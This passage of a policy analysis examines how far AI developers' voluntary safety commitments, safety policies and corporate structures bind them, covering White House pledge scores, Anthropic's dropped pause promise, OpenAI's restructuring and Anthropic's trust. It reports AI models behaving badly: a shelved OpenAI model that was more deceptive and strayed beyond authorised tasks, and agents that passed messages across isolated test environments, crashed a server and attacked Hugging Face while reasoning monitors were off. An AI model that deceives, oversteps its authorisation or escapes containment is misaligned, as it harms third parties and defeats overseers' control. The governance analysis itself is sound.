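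A more precise rule is not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a company that takes a vague principle seriously may do more than a detailed rule would have required, but outsiders can't easily tell it from a company that is ignoring the principle.

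Abbott and colleagues also do not regard more legalization as better in itself. Governments often choose soft agreements when they disagree about the right norm or are reluctant to give up control. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that softer arrangements have significant advantages and that governments, companies and activists often prefer them. The accord may be an example, since a harder agreement might have attracted fewer signatures. Meta's chief executive had reportedly advised Trump against federal oversight, yet he signed a promise to hire an auditor.

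Promises that nobody can enforce may still affect what people do, although the record of earlier AI pledges is mixed. They can change what others expect of a company, and they sometimes lead to binding rules. The international agreement on the ozone layer began in 1985 as a treaty that consisted mostly of general exhortations. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and binding obligations. The accord's signatories left room for a similar step when they wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If all six signatories do hire auditors, a law requiring auditors will cost them less, and they will have a reason to want their competitors to bear the same expense.

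## Whether companies keep promises that no one can enforce

AI companies faced no penalty for breaking the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well the fifteen original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024, had kept them. The average score was 52%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

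### What the White House scores can show

The companies had made eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

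Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. They then searched the documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on about three quarters of them. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, one indicator was whether a company was "empowering" its trust and safety team, which careful readers can easily interpret differently.

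All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. That commitment had three parts: security measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. No company got credit for all three. Anyone who steals the weights has the model itself and can remove the developer's safeguards.

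Because the scores are based on public disclosure, a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing that it had. A developer that keeps its weights on an isolated network with strict access controls and one that leaves them on an ordinary server both score zero if neither publishes anything about its security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. It may have a good reason to stay silent about security, since a full account of its defences would help a thief.

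The scores can also be too generous. Eight of the companies got full marks for labelling because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better.

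The firmest finding is therefore that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report within about six months of making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one and what they would not have done without it.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety policy

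At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. This promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. METR's December 2025 list has twelve published policies. Ten are from the original sixteen companies, and the other two are from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later. The six original signatories missing from the list include China's Zhipu.ai.

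Fewer companies met the February 2025 deadline. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's xAI published a draft that month that was largely placeholders, and its fuller version came six months late. Most signatories, including nearly all the large American developers, eventually kept the promise to publish a policy, though following the policy may be harder.

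Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. xAI's August 2025 policy ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A later xAI model scored 49%, which may be a coincidence or may mean that the company had begun to treat the limit as a target.

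Google's case is less clear. In its policy, Google promises to run new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated a mode of Gemini 3, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied, then said that it had run additional ones, which confirmed the model was safe. If it did run them, Google may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence.

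That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI's interpretation prevailed because nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it.

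A watchdog chose these cases because they looked bad, so they are not evidence of how often companies break their policies. They do show that a company can usually find an interpretation of its policy under which it has complied.

After a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted to some breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, which seems fair for a three-day delay. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. The change may well have been an improvement, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can double the time allowed after missing it.

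### Anthropic's promise to pause, before and after 2026

The most important change to any company's safety policy so far is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government in 2023. The policy described its strictest requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might take effect within a year or two.

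The promise lasted until February 2026, although Anthropic had loosened it before then. These are the main clauses on pausing in three versions of the policy.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | When it cannot meet the safety standard for its models' capabilities | When it cannot keep risks below acceptable levels | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them |
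| Training | Pause at a warning sign until the required protections are ready | Pause if a new model matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is ready | Delay as needed, but only in those two situations |
| A model already past the limit | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them | Use interim measures or, if those fail, withdraw the model or delete the weights | No set response |
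| Reckless rivals | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Their conduct helps determine whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |
| Preparation | Manage finances so that the company can afford a pause | Warn people inside the company and practise the procedures | None specified |

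The two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. They also leave a large gap, because Anthropic has no duty to wait if it is in a close race and at least one rival is careless. A promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice in that situation. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

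In 2023 the company rejected the argument it now relies on. In a footnote to its first policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

#### Anthropic's reasons

Besides its main worry, that less careful rivals would take the lead, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had not provided the clear warnings it expected. A model could pass most of the quick biology tests, but this did not show that it was dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation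 RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict promise that a company enforces on itself can make its risk assessments less honest.

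#### What the critics replied

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Taken literally, it didn't, because its 2023 policy allowed changes if the board approved them after consulting the company's trustees, and Anthropic followed a procedure of this kind. But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that most updates would be "incremental", and removing its central promise is hard to describe that way. People who relied on the promise had reason to feel misled, even though the company had never hidden its power to amend it.

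Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, which might have moved governments to act. If a company admits in a published report that the risk is high but releases the model anyway, the report will not have the same effect.

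They defend the change by arguing that Anthropic had only three realistic options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for reckless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

This defence is persuasive about honesty, but it implies that the promise would not have held when it mattered. It also leaves out a fourth option: Anthropic could have kept the promise until it faced the choice. It would then have had to drop the promise publicly over a particular dangerous model, which would have been far more embarrassing than a general revision made in advance.

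#### What the old policy achieved

One of the earlier promises seems to have changed a company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold for them. The safeguards included filters on users' questions and the model's answers about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop these filters and says they came at a reasonable cost, though we have only its word for what it would have done otherwise.

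But the same month, Anthropic revised the security standard for this level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It explained that the dangers it had in mind depended on many people misusing a model, which theft by a few employees would not greatly affect.

The 2026 policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 the company had met two of these goals: it had launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, so this is weak evidence about whether the company will meet the harder ones.

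Anthropic has since revised its definition of the threshold for automated research, most notably in July 2026. It decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company argued that such a trend might continue. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic controls the definition that determines when it must delay a model and when outsiders must review its risk reports.

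### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI's policy has moved in a similar direction. The trial version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of severe risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if its risk was rated high or lower.

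The April 2025 version replaced this with a system in which models above a threshold need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It also stopped treating persuasion as a category that needs its own thresholds. It added an exception under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

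If a model that helps people make biological weapons is already freely available, a second company's strict filter protects fewer people. Customers might also switch to the less careful company.

But the clause could lower standards across the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stops only 60%. The clause might allow OpenAI to drop to 70%, because its filter would still be more protective than the rival's. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both to justify weakening its own filter. Each could truthfully say it had added little to the danger, although together they had made dangerous help much easier to get. A second careless system can also add real risk, for instance if people who could not get the first one to work succeed with the second.

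The conditions make OpenAI's clause somewhat stricter than the exception in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Anthropic could lower its safeguards when a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to wait for a release. Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception. Neither company needed an outsider to agree that the conditions had been met, though OpenAI must tell the public if it makes an adjustment.

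The two policies developed differently, but both now make a developer's precautions depend partly on what its rivals do. The two-company model in the previous section predicts that companies would behave this way without a sanction.

### When developers have held back

Several times in 2026, companies have delayed products that they were ready to sell, which suggests that written promises do not always give way to competition.

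OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, but on 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

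Shelving the model was probably expensive, because OpenAI had paid to train it and rivals were competing for the same customers. But the company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait for a new flagship may have been only about a month longer than planned. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The shelving is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue when tests go badly, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the danger fell only on outsiders.

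The written policy probably doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. It calls for safeguards against misaligned models at some of these levels, but has no published limit on how deceptive a model may be. Even with the test results, an outsider could not have told from the framework whether OpenAI had to shelve the model. The "company standards" that Jain mentioned may be precise and strict, but OpenAI could presumably have changed them without telling anyone.

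The release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, fits the written policy better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened the model's protections as a result. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company first released the model only to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Here a threshold OpenAI had set in advance led to a public declaration and to restrictions on a product.

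OpenAI's declaration that its own model had crossed the threshold is also some evidence against Karnofsky's worry. But the declaration also promoted the model, since the company was presenting Astra as more capable than Anthropic's best models and close to AGI. Semafor compares the phased release with Anthropic's earlier restricted release of its Mythos model. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, as supporters of a "race to the top" hope companies will, although both companies had the same practical reason to give defenders a head start.

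OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 is harder to classify because it followed the Hugging Face breach, which had already embarrassed the company and harmed another business. Almost any management would have reviewed its security after that, with or without a written policy.

Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is the clearest case of a company acting on its own judgement when no rule required it to. Anthropic paused to let safety measures catch up, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Its 2023 policy would have required a delay for much the same reason. In the version it adopted in July 2026, Anthropic said only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it had no duty to.

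The old promise could still matter, even though the company stopped without it. Under the old policy, the pause could end once the required protections were in place. The new one leaves that decision open, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has resumed too early. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have found it easier to stop because each knew the other was having similar difficulties.

We could credit a written policy with a pause only if executives had wanted to go ahead and the policy stopped them. None of these cases clearly fits. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 come closest, since the company took costly precautions without being sure they were necessary, but it still released the model.

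### What happened to similar promises elsewhere

Other industries have made unenforceable promises for much longer, and some have better data. The closest parallel is Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted at the end of the 1980s. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to accept a code on pollution and safety, but in the programme's early years the association had no outside inspectors and did not punish members that ignored the code.

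King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that plants must report under federal law by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

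King and Lenox did not assign companies to the programme at random, so something else about the members may have slowed their progress. Still, the result is what we would expect if companies used membership to protect their reputation without doing the work. Outsiders could easily see which companies had joined but not which had changed, so members that did little still got much of the benefit.

This applies fairly well to the White House commitments and the 2026 accord, which are also shared promises with no set penalty, but there are two important differences. First, the AI companies that joined early scored better than later signatories, whereas Responsible Care attracted the worse polluters. However, the AI scores measure disclosure, while the chemical data measure emissions. Second, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same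 figures. Nobody has comparable figures for dangerous behaviour by AI models, so a similar failure among AI companies would be much harder to detect.

A promise might also work by changing what individual employees decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories that each posed an ethical problem at work. They told only some of the participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. They found no difference between the two groups' decisions.

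The experiment suggests that a developer should not expect much from a page of values that employees read when they join, but it applies only loosely to safety policies. Its participants answered hypothetical questions, faced no deadline or angry manager, and read a general code once. An AI developer's policy can assign staff, require particular tests and give an officer the authority to object. The experiment had 168 participants, so it could also have missed a small effect.

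In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when such promises do work. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations, report them to the government and correct them. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants improved their compliance.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those that had promised without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to follow through, perhaps because more of them meant it. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their word, so self-policing worked worst for the plants that most needed to change.

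These findings support self-regulation, but only alongside enforcement. Every plant in the study already had to obey a binding law, and government inspectors could visit it whether or not it had promised anything. Frontier developers have mostly made their promises without such inspectors, so the more encouraging results may not apply to them. The finding about competitors is probably the most relevant to AI, since both Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their policies because of what rivals might do. A developer would have less reason to think its own caution was wasted if it knew inspectors were watching its rivals just as closely.

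## Whether a company's legal structure can bind it

A board can usually rewrite a safety policy it has adopted, but a company's legal structure is harder to change. That structure determines who chooses the directors, whose interests they must serve and who can take them to court. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures, meant partly to keep investors from pushing safety aside. Each structure gives a small group of people power over the company, so how well it protects safety depends largely on whether those people learn of a danger in time and whether anyone can make them act.

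### What directors owe, and who can sue

Like most large American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic fall under Delaware company law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that meets both. A board can therefore delay a model for three months of testing if it believes a disaster would hurt the company later. The delay would be harder to defend if the board admitted that shareholders would never benefit. In a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware court ruled that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly gave up on increasing the company's value for shareholders.

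Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

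The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these interests. A director's decision meets the legal duty if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. The board of a public benefit corporation would probably meet that duty whether it kept a model's three months of testing or cut them to one, citing the company's need for revenue and the patients whom the model's medical research might help.

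Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over this balance. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at advocacy groups who fought the company's restructuring. At that valuation, shareholders would have needed about $17 billion of stock to sue. If OpenAI lists its shares, they will need only $2 million worth, a small sum for a pension fund. But shareholders usually want higher returns, and someone who fears a dangerous model but owns no shares cannot bring this claim.

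In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. The status protects directors from shareholders when they consider those interests, but does very little to compel them to do so.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so its directors owed their duties to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*), so on paper the board was unusually free to put safety before money.

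On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and no vote.

Within three days of the dismissal, however, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter too. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of those four directors had agreed to leave the board.

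The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They gave in because they could not make anyone stay and work for his successor, and a non-profit that controlled a company with no staff would have had little influence over AGI.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and a law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. If the board had shown employees test results from a dangerous model, more of them might have taken its side. Still, any overseer inside an AI company will depend on the staff in a similar way, particularly when employees hold valuable shares.

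### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its non-profit would no longer control. The non-profit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the plan. In Delaware the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

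OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with both offices, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. Only the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also dismiss them. The PBC's shareholders can dismiss directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but only up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The old structure therefore bound OpenAI to some extent, because two public officials could enforce the non-profit's purpose and the company could not waive their power.

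Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) lists what the public lost, including the cap on investors' returns and an earlier commitment that the non-profit would govern AGI itself. In exchange for its old rights, the OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI's public benefit corporation, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That right gives the people who are supposed to slow the company down a financial reason to speed it up.

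The safety terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware obtained nearly identical ones. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance. For example, a board deciding whether to hold a model back for another month of tests may not count the lost sales as a reason to release it.

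But the directors could argue that sales pay for the research the mission depends on, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. The mission is broad enough to allow commercial reasons like these, and a court would find it hard to tell a sincere argument from an excuse. The duty is also limited to safety and security. It does not expressly cover lobbying, for example, although a company can affect public safety considerably by opposing a law.

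The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require the PBC to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the two bodies also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions need approval.

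These terms come closer to a binding rule than anything in a safety policy. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes over it. The attorney general can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for instance by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. To help the state notice a breach, senior PBC staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year.

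The protection is weaker against changes the Foundation itself wants. Its board can give up its controlling shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but it does not need the state's consent. The attorney general could still sue, arguing that the directors had betrayed the mission. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, and would prefer Congress to grant frontier developers a federal charter and supervise them.

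### Nine directors on both boards

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation could dismiss the PBC's directors if they ignored a danger, but most of the people voting on the dismissal would be those same directors.

The nine directors owe duties to both organisations and must take annual training on keeping them separate. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), and both banks are OpenAI customers.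 The PBC's own board decides whether a director with such a tie counts as independent.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by early September. Paul Christiano then joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

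Christiano's appointment meets the requirement only if he stayed off the PBC's board, which is unclear from the announcement as Сизов reported it. The two states' terms also differ slightly. Delaware requires at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only the Foundation. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. California seems unlikely to insist on that reading, since the clause was arguably intended for a newcomer with Christiano's views.

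The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026. The first was due around the end of October, and whether OpenAI met that deadline is unconfirmed. A court could easily recognise a missing or late report, unlike a failure to consider only the mission.

### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

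Kolter was under oath, and the delays are stronger evidence than most oversight boards in the industry can offer. But he did not publicly name the models, explain the delays or say how long they lasted. A week's wait for a missing test result would do OpenAI little harm. The lack of resistance could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything management would refuse. A request to cancel a flagship model just before a rival's launch would be a better test of that authority.

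The committee's members are part-time directors, and they may also lack the means to find problems for themselves. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on its staff worked on overseeing the PBC. Taylor testified in the same trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization".

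Under the memorandum, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and access it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore probably have had a team of engineers if the Foundation had insisted. The Foundation can also afford to hire its own, since it is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

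### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious public test of these arrangements. Some people inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for two months. In May a team noticed that AI agents were leaving one another messages across test environments that should have been isolated, but the team did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

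OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. The automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

OpenAI has not disclosed how far up the company the early warnings went, whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier containment failures, or whether the committee had a say in resuming the tests. The memorandum entitles Kolter to attend the PBC's board meetings and receive whatever its directors receive. Those rights would not have alerted him if the staff who handled the warnings never told the directors.

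The staff who traced the activity in June were in the best position to act, since they could have recommended stopping the test. Executives could have ordered a halt on 4 July. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, was of little use because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The committee also oversees model development, so it could probably have demanded better isolation between the agents, but only if it had known the isolation was failing. After the breach, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation, which is a sensible job but came too late to help Hugging Face.

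Not For Private Gain suggests that the incident may show a breach of the mission-only duty, but this is hard to establish from the public facts. The duty applies to directors, whereas employees made the known decisions and may simply have misjudged the danger. If the directors never discussed the tests, they did not weigh profit against safety, and the better complaint is that they failed to oversee the company. The memorandum did not set a rule for when staff must take a problem to the committee. Such a rule might have helped more in June than the power to halt a release.

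### The promise to stop and assist

The Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a careful, like-minded rival that is close to AGI, and will assist it instead. This is perhaps the most unusual promise any frontier developer has made. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

The attorneys general made the Charter part of their settlement, and a Delaware official called it one of the key concessions. But the memorandum only requires the PBC to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the Charter's promise to stop competing would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not there. California would have an obvious complaint if OpenAI deleted the Charter from its website, but if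 OpenAI left it there and went on competing, the state would have to prove that a particular rival was close enough to AGI, careful enough and close enough to OpenAI in its values.

This question could arise soon. In August 2026 Altman told Time that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival or two may well be about as close. OpenAI could reply that no rival is getting there first, or that the rival is not careful enough to deserve help, and OpenAI would judge both points itself. The settlement has still made the promise slightly harder to ignore, because the Foundation's directors could cite it if they wanted the company to stop, and an attorney general could cite it against directors who never considered the question.

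### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a PBC with no non-profit above it, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. In 2023 it announced a substitute, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It holds Class T shares, which carry almost no claim on profits but let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, and they were to gain the power to elect a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

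Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The trustees, who serve one-year terms, have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company. Christiano was one of the original five, so he has had a formal role in overseeing both companies.

By October 2026 the trust was entitled to four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board but had filled only three. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one trust-appointed director had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet replaced him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a representative of investors. The chief executive generally has the deciding vote in a tie. If the trust's directors had opposed a release that month and the others had supported it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter himself. The trustees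 could have prevented this by filling the seat.

Even with all four directors, the trust's influence is indirect. Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's current safety policy gives them a vote on some risk reports, but the company can amend that policy after consulting them. Otherwise they can try to persuade the directors they elected and, if that fails, replace them with people who will vote for a delay or even for a new chief executive. That could take weeks, whereas the company can release a model in a day. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true mainly in this indirect sense.

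The trustees also need to find out about the model before they can act. They receive advance notice of certain major steps and may ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust.

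#### Who can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

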